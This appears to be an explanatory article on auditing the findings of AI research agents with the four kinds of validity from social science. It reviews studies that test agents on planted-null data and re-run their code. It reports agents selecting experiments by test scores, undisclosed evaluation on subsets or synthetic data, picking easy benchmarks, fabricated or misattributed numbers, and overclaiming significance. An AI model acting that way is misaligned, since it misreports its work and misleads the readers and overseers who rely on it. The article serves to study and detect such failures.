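# Auditing the Findings of AI Research Agents with the Four Kinds of Validity from Social Science

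## The four kinds of validity and what an AI research agent produces

An AI research agent is a system that uses a large language model to plan, run and write up empirical research with little human help. Developers often present these systems as "AI scientists". In the social sciences, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. Psychologists and education researchers have been classifying the ways a conclusion can go wrong since the 1950s, and since 1979 many have used four categories: statistical-conclusion, internal, construct and external validity.

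The four kinds of validity also suit much of what a research agent produces, because its output has the familiar form of a comparison, a number, and a sentence about what the number means. A finding is an empirical claim in an agent's report, together with the evidence for it. The auditor is the person, program or other language model that checks the finding.

### From question to paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 24 working systems, most of them for research on AI itself. In 21 of them, a person contributes at some point, for instance by supplying a topic, a code template or a baseline paper to improve on. The agent then searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and a language model or a small panel of people scores the proposals for novelty. Next, the agent writes code for an experiment and runs it. It reads the output or error message,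 edits the code, and runs it again.

A run is one execution of a program, including its code, settings, random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) and output. A paper may be based on a few runs or hundreds. Once the agent rates its results as good enough, it analyses them, draws the figures and drafts the manuscript. In some systems, a language model then grades the draft as an automated reviewer, and a poor grade can start another round.

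The agent sees its results before it decides what to report, and usually nothing outside the system intervenes in between. Nine of the 24 systems feed results back into the choice of the next step. Ding and colleagues found that some kind of internal score triggered this in seven of the nine, and for an eighth they had only the developers' word that the loop existed. The ninth, a materials-science platform called CAMEO that predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to select the next experiment. These counts are rough. When a second coder relabelled ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy only half the time.

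Besides the paper, the agent leaves a record of its plans, code, logs, raw outputs and failed runs. In principle this record can be far fuller than a human laboratory's, since every command passes through software that can log it, but readers see much less of it. Of the 24 systems, 83% came with public code and 71% with the prompts, but only 38% with the seeds or execution traces that would let someone reproduce a run. The AI Scientist (2024), an early system that went from idea to manuscript, came with code, prompts, seeds and traces, while Jr. AI Scientist (2025) came with code alone. An auditor who has only the code can see what the agent could have done, but not which run produced the number in the abstract.

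Outsiders can't easily tell how much research now takes this form, but Anthropic has given a figure for its own work. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and worked fully autonomously on none of it. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

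The 26% should itself be audited, because it depends on what counts as leading and on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which sets out the method, also promises outside evaluators access to internal data, but access does not resolve every question. The evaluation organisation METR saw a good deal of internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

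Agents are no longer weakest at executing code. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. So an agent can usually get an experiment to run, but the experiment may not support the claim in the abstract. Social scientists were studying this problem long before AI agents existed.

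### Where the four kinds came from

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell and the education researcher Julian Stanley published *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research on Teaching*. Their readers worked in schools, where they often could not assign pupils to classes at random, and needed to know which rival explanations of a result each study design could rule out. Campbell and Stanley separated internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment) from external validity (which other people, settings, treatments and measures the effect extends to). They listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity, and scored sixteen designs against the list.

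A threat to validity is a specific, checkable way an inference could be wrong. One of the original twelve is "maturation", in which pupils grow older during a study and may improve for that reason alone. Another is "instrumentation", in which the measuring procedure changes between the first test and the second. The list came from experience of how studies had failed, and nobody claimed it was complete. Readers can use it to turn a vague doubt about a study into something they can check.

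Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded the two kinds of validity to four in *Quasi-Experimentation* (1979). Internal validity had covered both whether two things vary together and whether one causes the other, so they made the first question a separate kind, statistical-conclusion validity. They also separated construct validity, which concerns what a study's treatments and measures stand for, from external validity. Most people now cite the 2002 edition, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, by William Shadish, Cook and Campbell. It keeps the four kinds and extends construct validity to a study's people and settings. It also recommends asking three questions about a threat to validity, which apply directly to audits: how the threat would apply in this case, whether there is evidence that it is plausible and not merely possible, and whether it pushes in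 the same direction as the reported effect, since otherwise it cannot explain that effect away.

The boundaries between the kinds of validity have changed. Cook and Campbell classified "resentful demoralization", in which people in the control group learn what they are missing and stop trying, as a threat to internal validity. The 2002 book moved it to construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a recent restatement for AI, lists it under internal validity again. An auditor can put a threat under either heading, as long as someone finds and checks it.

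That restatement appeared in May 2026 and concerns trials in which researchers give only some people access to an AI system and compare how the two groups perform. It adopts the four kinds of validity from the 2002 book, adds a fifth principle covering transparency, repeatability and verification, and turns all five into 33 guidelines. Some of the threats to validity it describes are new, such as "model version drift", where a provider silently updates the model during a study. It excludes evaluations that only run models on benchmarks, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

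The scheme therefore needs some adapting for an agent's experiments, which mostly study models, prompts and training runs. Demoralization no longer applies, but instrumentation still does, for example when a language model that grades answers changes version between one batch and the next.

### One finding, four inferences

Suppose an agent reports that method A makes models more honest than method B. It took one small open-weight model, trained five copies with each method, and gave all ten copies a 500-question honesty test. The copies trained with A averaged 71%, those trained with B 66%. A reader who accepts the agent's sentence has accepted four things:

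- Copies trained with A score higher than copies trained with B, by more than the ordinary variation between copies.
- The choice of method raised the scores, and no other difference between the two groups did.
- What went up is honesty, and what raised it is method A as other researchers understand it.
- The same would happen with other models, other questions and larger scales.

Statistical-conclusion validity concerns whether the data justify saying that two things are related, and how strongly. Here it depends on how much the scores of the five copies within each group vary. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of *s* points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is *s* × √(2/5). With *s* = 2, a 95% confidence interval for the five-point gap runs from about 2 to 8 points. With *s* = 4, it runs from about −1 to 11, so the agent cannot rule out that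 the methods are equal, but it cannot conclude that they are equal either, because the interval also includes large effects. Even the narrower interval does not show why the scores differ or what they mean.

Suppose *s* is 2 and the gap is statistically reliable. The logs show that the agent's first script for method B ran out of memory, and that the agent restarted it with half as many training steps. Every score is accurate and the interval is correct, but the shorter training may explain the whole gap. This is a problem of internal validity, which concerns whether the named cause, rather than something else in the study, produced the result. If both methods had trained for the same number of steps, the auditor could say that A caused the gap in this experiment. The auditor still wouldn't know which part of A was responsible (a "method" is usually a bundle of data, prompts and settings),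 or whether the gap would remain after more training.

Construct validity is the degree to which a study's measures and treatments match their names. The agent measured honesty by marking answers to 500 factual questions against a key. This scores a model that does not know an answer the same as one that knows it but tells the user something more welcome, though only the second is dishonest. If method A teaches the model more facts, the model's score goes up with no change in honesty. The treatment's name needs checking too, since the agent may have coded a simplified version of A and kept the label. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question". Even a perfect honesty test would not show that method A caused the difference, and a second good test might give a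 gap of a different size.

External validity is whether a result holds for other data, models, scales and settings. The agent's sentence refers to "models" in general, but the agent has tested only one small model on one set of questions. Repeating the comparison on ten more models would help a great deal, but it would not correct a mistake about what caused the gap. If the same script gave method B half as much training every time, the gap would appear in all eleven models because of the difference in training, not the method.

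### Validity belongs to an inference

Shadish, Cook and Campbell define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, so the term doesn't apply to a study or a benchmark itself. No design guarantees validity. Random assignment makes many causal inferences safer, but a randomized experiment can still support a false one if, for example, the control group also gets the treatment.

An audit should return a verdict on each claim, because the same results can support one claim and not another. In the honesty example, "Method A makes models more honest" may fail on three counts while a more modest claim about the same ten scores holds up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for writing the modest version, which specifies the population, the treatment, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. Adapted to the example,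 and assuming equal training, it would give something like this: "In copies of this one model, training with A instead of B raised the score on this 500-question test by 5 points (95% interval 2 to 8). Any wider claim needs more evidence." The paper treats failure to fit the template as a typical sign of overreach. The remedy for a failed claim is often to rewrite it.

### Disputes over the typology

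Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the basic minimum, without which no experiment can be interpreted. Lee Cronbach, who had set out the idea of construct validity with Paul Meehl in 1955, thought this priority was a mistake. In *Designing Evaluations of Educational and Social Programs* (1982), he argued that a causal statement about one past experiment is worth little to someone deciding what to do next, who wants to know what will happen in a different school with a somewhat different programme. Cronbach preferred a less certain answer to that question over a more certain one about the local cause from a narrow, artificial study.

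In 1986 Campbell conceded some limits of internal validity by suggesting that it be renamed "local molar causal validity". "Local" means that the claim applies only to the experiment at hand, and "molar" means that it concerns the whole treatment package, without identifying which part worked. He still held that research could not do without internal validity. The 2002 book gives it a special place in research designed to test causes but drops the suggestion that it comes first in all research. The 2026 guidelines go a little further and reject any fixed hierarchy.

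Cronbach's complaint is somewhat stronger when applied to research agents. An agent can often repeat a comparison on several more models by paying only for the computing time, so expense is a weaker excuse for narrow studies than it was in a school district. But the script that put method B at a disadvantage suggests why Campbell continued to put internal validity first. Running a flawed script on more models repeats its error in each comparison.

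Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, objected to dividing validity into kinds. Testing specialists had their own list (content, criterion and construct validity), and a test publisher could pick whichever kind was easiest to demonstrate. In his chapter "Validity" (1989), Messick argued that validity is a single concept centred on construct validity, and that the question is always whether evidence and theory together support a particular interpretation and use of a score. He considered the consequences of using the score part of that question. He named two ways a measure can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it is meant to capture (construct underrepresentation), or it can respond to something extraneous (construct-irrelevant variance). The honesty test above has the second fault, and it also has the first if it never puts the model under pressure to deceive.

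Messick has a strong point that there is little use in asking what caused a score to rise until someone knows what the score means. But his scheme grew up around the interpretation of test scores, and it helps less directly with the shortened training run, which spoils the comparison however well the test measures honesty. Agents' findings are mostly comparisons, which is the better argument for keeping four separate kinds of validity. Focusing on only one of them is also risky. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites an argument by Simine Vazire and colleagues (2022) that psychology's reformers, preoccupied with failed replications, concentrated on statistical-conclusion validity and neglected the rest. The paper suggests that AI researchers, who have recently taken up construct validity in their reviews of benchmarks, may be narrowing their view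 in a similar way.

### Where the framework stops

Campbell and Stanley's framework assumes that somebody collected the data and copied the numbers correctly into the paper, and none of its twelve threats covers an experimenter who makes up the scores. Human researchers do not always meet this assumption. A 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues, which the 2026 guidelines cite, found nontrivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, in fields that already require authors to share data and code. It is unsafe to start from this assumption with agents, because they sometimes report a number that no run produced (fabrication) or attach a real number to the wrong experiment, metric or run (misattribution).

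The fifth principle in the guidelines fills part of this gap. It has four levels: researchers disclose what they did; they share the materials; an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and that the code produces the reported output; and others test whether the result survives a repeat of the same analysis, a different reasonable analysis, or new data. According to the guidelines, outsiders cannot assess any of the four kinds of validity without enough openness. But openness is no substitute for validity, because a fully open study can still be flawed.

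Claims at the other end need none of this. When an agent proves a theorem in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program checks every step, and the result does not depend on a sample, a control group or anyone's opinion. Ding and colleagues call this the purest case of built-in verification. A person still has to check whether the formal statement is the theorem that the paper describes in words, which is similar to the question of construct validity.

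Several well-known AI discoveries are close to this end. FunSearch, for example, kept only programs that passed an automatic evaluator. Physical experiments are further from it than one might expect. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists later disputed how it had identified them. A claim that one training method beats another has no such checker, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other empirical claim.

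### The order of an audit

Before assessing any of the four kinds of validity, the auditor estimates how often the agent goes wrong by giving it problems with known answers, including some where the right answer is that there is no effect. The auditor then collects the agent's records, re-runs the code, and traces each number in the paper to the run that produced it. If no run produced a number, any claim that depends on it fails at this stage, however careful the design.

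Auditors usually check the numbers that survive for statistical-conclusion validity first, then internal, construct and external validity. This order saves them from looking for the cause of a gap that may be noise, or asking how widely an effect generalises before they know what the effect is. It does not rank the kinds by importance. An auditor who sides with Messick might read the 500 questions first, and if they plainly measure general knowledge, the claim about honesty fails without a re-run. Auditors also make mistakes, particularly when they are language models, so the audit must also measure how often the auditor passes a bad finding or rejects a good one.

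## Testing the agent on problems whose answers are known

When a research agent concludes that method A beats method B, it makes the same kind of decision as a statistical test. A textbook test has a known false-positive rate (how often it reports an effect when none exists), and statisticians can calculate its power (how often it detects a real effect of a given size). Neither rate is known for an agent, because it chooses which analyses to try and how much evidence is enough. Its past papers don't help much, because in real research nobody has the true answers to check them against. The auditor therefore gives the agent problems whose answers were fixed in advance and counts its mistakes.

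The simplest problem of this kind is a dataset with no signal, where any effect the agent reports is a false positive. In the honesty example, the auditor could give the agent one training script twice, under the names A and B, and see how often it reports that one is better. The auditor also needs problems with a real effect, because an agent that always answered "no difference" would never produce a false positive.

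Researchers have also flipped a known share of the labels in a dataset, which limits the accuracy a legitimate method can reach. They have also invented tasks that appear nowhere on the internet. These are useful because a language model has probably been trained on the popular benchmarks and many published solutions, so a high score on those benchmarks may come from memorization.

### Forecasting returns that contain no signal

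In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) tested four agents on simulated monthly returns of a financial asset. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors with their names removed. It had to build a forecasting model and say whether the model would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all returns so far. It could also answer that no model would. The agents had no internet access, and each could make up to 40 calls to run code or evaluate a specification.

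Liu generated 350 series. In 110 of them, no predictor had any connection to the returns, so any claim of success was a false positive. In the rest, one predictor weakly predicted returns, explaining at most 1% of their variance. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on the same series, corrected for testing nine predictors (the eight supplied and the average return over the past year).

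On the 110 series without a signal, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 34%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35%. The regression test did so in 8%, above its nominal rate of 5%. Some of the excess may be due to chance, since 51% of a subset of 80 series contained a predictor that looked significant before the correction, compared with 39% in a much larger simulated set.

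The agents broke no rule, because the instructions didn't specify a significance level. Each agent applied its own standard of evidence, and the experiment measured how lenient that standard was. A more lenient standard also detects more real signals. Of the 80 series with the strongest signal, Terra claimed success on 84%, Opus on 74% and Sol on 57%, compared with 56% for the regression test.

To separate skill from leniency, Liu loosened the regression test until it produced as many false positives as each agent, then compared detection rates again. None of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage over the loosened test. Opus's detection rate was 10 percentage points lower than the equally lenient test's in one version of the comparison (95% interval −21 to 2) and 6 points higher in another (−6 to 14). Qwen3-32B did clearly worse, reporting success in 44% of the series with the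 strongest signal and in 40% of otherwise similar series with no signal. The comparison favours the regression test because the only signal Liu planted was a single linear predictor, which that test is designed to detect.

### Adding a 5% rule

Liu then added a sentence to the three commercial agents' instructions, telling them to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". The sentence did not specify which test to use or how to make the correction.

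| | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Detection, no rule | Detection, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

OpenAI serves Sol and Terra under undated names, so the models behind them can change without notice. Liu therefore reran both without the rule, which is why their "no rule" figures differ from the earlier ones.

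On the series without a signal, 100 verdicts changed from success to something else and none changed the other way. The increase in missed signals varied a great deal by model. Opus with the rule detected 45% of the strongest signals, while a regression test about equally strict would detect about 39%. Sol and Terra missed far more than necessary. They detected 6% and 15%, while even a regression test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 25%. Liu has not shown that the rule holds the false-positive rate at 5%, since the 95% interval for Opus runs from 1% to 8%.

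Liu also had a fixed statistical test, rather than the agent, make the final decision. The agent submitted its forecasting model, and the test judged the model's forecasts on 360 later months that the agent had never seen. The test gave false positives in at most 5% of cases and detected 25–28% of the strongest signals. With the rule, Opus detected more than this, and Sol and Terra detected less. The fixed test also gives the auditor an error rate that doesn't depend on the agent's own idea of sufficient evidence.

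### What a positive report is worth

An auditor can combine the two rates into a likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds that an effect is real by this ratio gives the odds after a positive report:

odds after = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

Suppose one in ten of the ideas an agent tests is correct, so the odds are 1 to 9. For Opus without the rule, the likelihood ratio is 0.74 ÷ 0.34, or about 2.2. The odds become 2.2 to 9, so a positive report is correct about 20% of the time. With the rule, the ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.03 = 15, the odds become 15 to 9, and a positive report is correct about 62% of the time.

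Suppose the same calculation starts with 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are correct. Without the rule, Opus reports 74 of the correct ideas and 306 of the incorrect ones. With the rule, it reports 45 correct ideas and 27 incorrect ones, so it misses 29 more real effects but makes 279 fewer false claims. If a cheap follow-up experiment will test every claim, the agent without the rule may be the better one to use, but a reader who has only the paper should want the agent with the rule.

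A negative report changes the chance that an effect is real less than a positive one does. If that chance starts at 10%, a negative report from Opus lowers it to about 4% without the rule and about 6% with it.

Two of the inputs are uncertain. The starting figure of 10% is an assumption, and the results depend on it. For ideas with an even chance of being correct, a positive report would be right about 69% of the time without the rule and 94% with it. The false-positive rate under the rule is based on only a few cases. If the true rate were 8%, the upper end of Liu's interval, a positive report from Opus would be correct about 38% of the time, and if it were 1%, about 83%. Sol's observed false-positive rate was zero, so its ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate can't be calculated. The interval for Sol's false-positive rate extends to 3%, and with a detection rate of 6% the ratio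 could be as low as 2, slightly worse than for Opus without the rule.

Measuring a small false-positive rate takes many test problems. An agent that makes no false claims on 20 datasets without a signal could still have a false-positive rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes about 60 such datasets with no false claims.

### Four probes of two research systems

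Liu's experiment counts wrong conclusions but does not show where in the research process an agent goes wrong. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed four probes to find specific faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

The researchers invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, in which a program receives a sequence of coloured shapes and must accept or reject it according to a hidden rule. A rule might require an even number of squares and a red fourth shape. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they controlled the difficulty and could be fairly sure that the task was not in any model's training data.

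**Planted noise.** The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test sets or in all the data, without telling the system. A method that learned the hidden rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70% on the test, because it would disagree with the flipped labels. A score well above that suggests that the test labels have leaked into training. The researchers also told the system that the best previous score was 80% or 70%, which gave it a target to beat.

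Each system completed 20 runs. One Agent Laboratory run is an example of an honest result, with 99.6% on clean training labels and 79.8% on both the validation and test sets. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling five times, scoring 80.3%, 100% and 100% against a ceiling of 80%, and 97.5% and 100% against a ceiling of 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded it once, scoring 71% against a ceiling of 70%.

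The researchers concluded that neither system had peeked at the test data. But both had sometimes evaluated their methods on a subset of the data, or on synthetic data they had generated. Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose this, and The AI Scientist v2's sometimes did not. This misleads readers much as leakage would, because the score does not measure performance on the stated test.

Checking scores against the ceiling is an imperfect test. Another Agent Laboratory run also used synthetic data, but it scored 66%, which was below the ceiling and so raised no suspicion. A score slightly above the ceiling is also weak evidence of a problem, because chance alone typically moves a score of 70% by about two points on a subset of 500 examples.

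Some summaries give the opposite result on peeking. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about the same study, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems peek at test data, and the written summary of the talk repeats this. The paper defines the test and reports all 40 runs, so its finding is the one to use. The disagreement may be partly over the word "peek", because the paper did find that test scores influence the later choice of which experiment to report.

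**Swapped test scores.** To examine that choice, the researchers took 20 projects from each system, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They ran the system's own scoring function ten times per project to pick the best candidate. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and repeated the selection. A selector that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing as before.

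After the swap, Agent Laboratory picked the top candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 fell from 82% to 31.5%, and in 49% of trials it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, which it had never done before the swap. A test set is held out only if it played no part in developing or choosing the method. Once a system uses the test set to choose a winner, the winning score will tend to be too high, even if every number is genuine.

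**Choice of benchmark.** The researchers gave each system 20 versions of the task, ranging from very easy to very hard, and asked it to select four. The versions had random five-letter names and were listed in random order. Agent Laboratory made a selection in 945 of 1,000 runs. In 82.4% of those, it took the first four on the list, which random picking would do about once in 4,800 attempts. When the researchers removed the previous best scores from the instructions, the rate fell only slightly, to 79.6%.

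The AI Scientist v2 did respond to those scores. When it could see them, 47.1% of its explicit selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When it could not, 18.0% did, which is close to an even spread. These percentages cover only the third or so of its research plans that named their benchmarks. A reader of either system's paper would see only four benchmarks and a plausible reason for choosing them, whether the choice was careless, as with Agent Laboratory, or made the results look better, as with The AI Scientist v2.

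To test the choice of metric, the researchers defined two equally reasonable accuracy scores. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours. They then added noise that lowered one score more than the other, so that a system looking for high scores would clearly favour the less affected one.

Agent Laboratory's choice of which scores to report depended mainly on their order in the instructions. With the shape score listed first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the noise had made it worse than the colour score. With the colour score first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it replaced them with other measures, such as F1 (a common alternative to accuracy) or the training loss. The researchers found no evidence that either system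 picked metrics to make its results look good, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a strong tendency to do so.

These were 2025 systems running on older models. The AI Scientist v2, for example, used OpenAI's o3-mini for its code. Nobody seems to have repeated the four probes on the agents of late 2026 and published the results, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The probes are still useful, and an auditor can rebuild them with new hidden rules. Luo and colleagues also found that a language model detects these faults much better from logs and code than from the paper alone.

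### How far the error rates carry over

The same model can have very different error rates under different instructions. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and let them choose the outcome, the follow-up date and the subgroup. Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result in 54% of the datasets and GPT-6.1 Sol in 88%. In Liu's experiment, Sol had the lower error rate, 16% against 34% for Opus, and it made no false claims with the 5% rule.

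So the auditor has to measure the false-positive rate of the whole setup, including the instructions, the tools and the kind of question, rather than of the model alone. Even a remark about earlier research can change how often an agent claims success. In a separate experiment on 160 series, some with a signal and some without, Liu told the agents either that prior research pointed to a genuine signal or that success was very unlikely. Opus claimed success in 61% of series after the encouraging remark and 32% after the discouraging one. Terra did so in 87% and 34%. Real research briefs contain many such remarks, so the test problems should use the wording of the real brief.

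There is some evidence that error rates on simulated data carry over to real data when the instructions stay the same. Gunsilius and colleagues gave another agent, GPT-6-Luna, both simulated trials and data from three published economics studies. In two of the studies they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, and in the third they added a column for an experiment that never took place. Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of the simulated datasets and 97% of the real ones. The similarity is encouraging, but rates so close to 100% can't vary much, so the comparison would be more informative for an agent with a rate of, say, 30% on simulated data.

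A positive report from Luna under these instructions is almost no evidence of a real effect. When the researchers added a real effect to the simulated data, Luna reported a significant result every time, but it did so almost as often when there was no effect, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.02. The analyses it chose were sound in themselves, since its programs gave significant results only 4–6% of the time on fresh data with no effect. The excess false positives came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data. The researchers brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% by replaying the agent on subsamples and correcting its p-values for that choice.

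The most relevant test problem is one that the auditor makes from the dataset under study. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled each column of 11 datasets separately, which destroys all the relationships in the data. They had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no research question about each dataset on a scale from 0 to 100, doing so 100 times with the real data and 100 times with the shuffled data.

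The agent's answers leaned towards yes on five datasets, where they differed clearly from its answers on shuffled data, and towards no on another five. The remaining dataset concerned whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results. The average answer was a weak yes (56), but the answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data for the researchers to trust it. A single run could produce a yes on any of the 11 datasets. When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

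An auditor who borrows this method should make the shuffled dataset look genuine. In early trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed that the sample sizes in the documentation did not match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile them. Shuffling removes confounding (when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome) along with the signal, so the test shows how often chance misleads the agent but not how often confounding does.

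To test for those other mistakes, the auditor has to plant the fault or use problems that experts have already solved. *DISCERN* (2026), a three-level benchmark built on real public datasets, includes planted confounds and faulty tools. Agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations at the first level, which covers data integrity, 34.2% at the second, which covers checking an analysis, and 0.6% at the third, which requires them to propose hypotheses and revise them under criticism. A perfect score is a demanding standard, and agents lost some marks for rejecting sound data, a mistake that a test made only of bad datasets would miss.

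*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 425 hypothesis-testing tasks from published research and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. In one, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the purity of the sample. It identified several outliers but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and it reported a significant association that those few points had produced. A rank-based test found no significant association. The answer key for such tasks is an expert's analysis, so a score measures agreement with experts. That is close to correctness but not the same, because an agent could lose marks for a different but equally defensible analysis.

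An agent's stated confidence is not much use as a substitute for this testing, though it would take less effort to get. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and estimate how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. The estimates correlated only weakly with the actual results, at 0.34 for real data and 0.18 for shuffled data. In Liu's experiment, when Opus claimed success, it gave its forecasting model an average 59% chance of beating the benchmark over the following 360 months. The model did so 41% of the time.

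## Collecting the record and re-running the code

An auditor who knows an agent's error rate still has to decide whether a particular paper is right. To do that, the auditor needs to examine the record the agent left and re-run its code.

### Dividing the paper into claims

One sentence in an abstract often contains several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose the agent in the honesty example wrote that method A raises honesty by five points, on every type of question, without adding training time. To check the five-point gap, the auditor needs the scores of all ten trained copies. To check that the gap appears on every type of question, the auditor needs those scores broken down by type, and to check the claim about training time, the auditor needs the training times. The auditor lists the three claims separately because one can be true while the others are false. For each,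 the auditor writes down where it appears in the paper, which output would support it, and how close a new result must come to count as a match.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, turned this procedure into instructions and checking scripts for coding agents, general-purpose agents that write and run programs. The rule for deciding whether a result matches depends on the kind of claim. A single number must fall within a set tolerance. Random samples must have similar averages, spreads or other summaries, since two samples never agree point by point. If the claim is about a pattern, such as which terms drop out of an equation, the pattern must reappear. A similar-looking figure is enough only when the claim is about how something looks. The agent must record the rule before judging the output so that it can't relax the rule after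 a poor result.

Hans and Bilionis tried the procedure on four papers by human authors, with three runs each. All 12 runs finished, and the agent marked all 158 claims as matched. This score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent chose the claims and wrote the matching rules itself, and it received up to ten follow-up prompts to continue until everything matched. It also split the same paper into different numbers of claims on different runs. Someone other than the agent under audit should therefore write the list of claims and the matching rules before seeing any new results.

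### What a complete record contains

Hans and Bilionis wrote scripts that log the command, working directory, start and finish times and error messages of each run. The scripts also store a hash of each output file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and link the file to its code, configuration and seed. The log keeps failed runs and runs that the agent later replaced. An auditor needs all of this, along with the agent's plan and data, because each missing item rules out a later check.

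| Item | What it should include | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The hypothesis, main measure and intended comparisons, dated before the first run | Tell a planned analysis from one the agent chose after seeing results |
| Code | Every file the run used, including helper files and the scoring script | Re-run the experiment, or check that the method matches its name |
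| Data | Raw data, cleaned data and the division into training and test sets | Look for test data in the training set, or repeat the cleaning |
| Seeds | The seed for every source of randomness in each run | Repeat a run exactly |
| Environment | Package versions, hardware, system settings and exact model versions | Tell a fault in the code from a difference between machines |
| Logs and raw outputs | Time-stamped commands, errors and unedited results, such as the answer to each test question | Match a number to a run, or mark the answers again |
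| Failed and discarded runs | Every run that crashed or that the agent replaced or left out | Count how many analyses the agent tried |

If the seeds are missing from the record, the auditor can choose new ones and see how much the result changes, but nobody can reconstruct a list of abandoned runs afterwards. In the honesty example, the log of the crash and restart may be the only evidence that method B got half as much training. It is safer for the software that launches the agent's commands to log them from the start than for the agent to describe its work at the end. A dated plan also works as a preregistration, a public commitment to an analysis before the results are known.

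Outsiders rarely get the whole record. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of systems come with public code, but only 38% come with seeds or execution traces. These figures are more reliable than their figures on autonomy, because the two coders agreed more often about what developers had released. An auditor needs both the agent's own source code and the experiment code that the agent wrote for a given paper, but a developer can publish the first without the second.

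An incomplete record can prevent an auditor from checking a paper's claims, even when the code is available. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 numerical results and figure labels from 144 AI-written papers, all of which came with code. The agent read the code and ran it where necessary. It confirmed 50% of the claims, found that the code or logs contradicted 21%, and could neither confirm nor contradict the other 29%.

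Most of the uncheckable claims came from the 27 accepted papers from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. The agent could not settle 68.5% of the claims in those papers, compared with 1.7% in papers from FARS, a 2026 research agent. Some experiments took too long to run, so a better record would not have settled every case. An audit report should keep "could not check" separate from "checked and found wrong", because a reader who sees only the share of confirmed claims will confuse the two.

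### Re-running, repeating and rebuilding

Researchers use the words "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently, so it is clearer to describe what the auditor does.

Re-running means executing the agent's own code with the same data, seeds and settings. If this gives the reported number, the auditor knows that the code produces it. Even correct code does not always return exactly the same number. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, ran the code of published studies three times each, and one result was 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. The auditor needs to know how much a result normally varies between runs before calling a small difference a mismatch.

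Repeating a study means running it again with a change that should not affect the result. Using new seeds shows how much the result depends on chance in training or sampling. Giving a new agent session the same question and data, but none of the earlier code, shows how much the result depends on the agent's choices.

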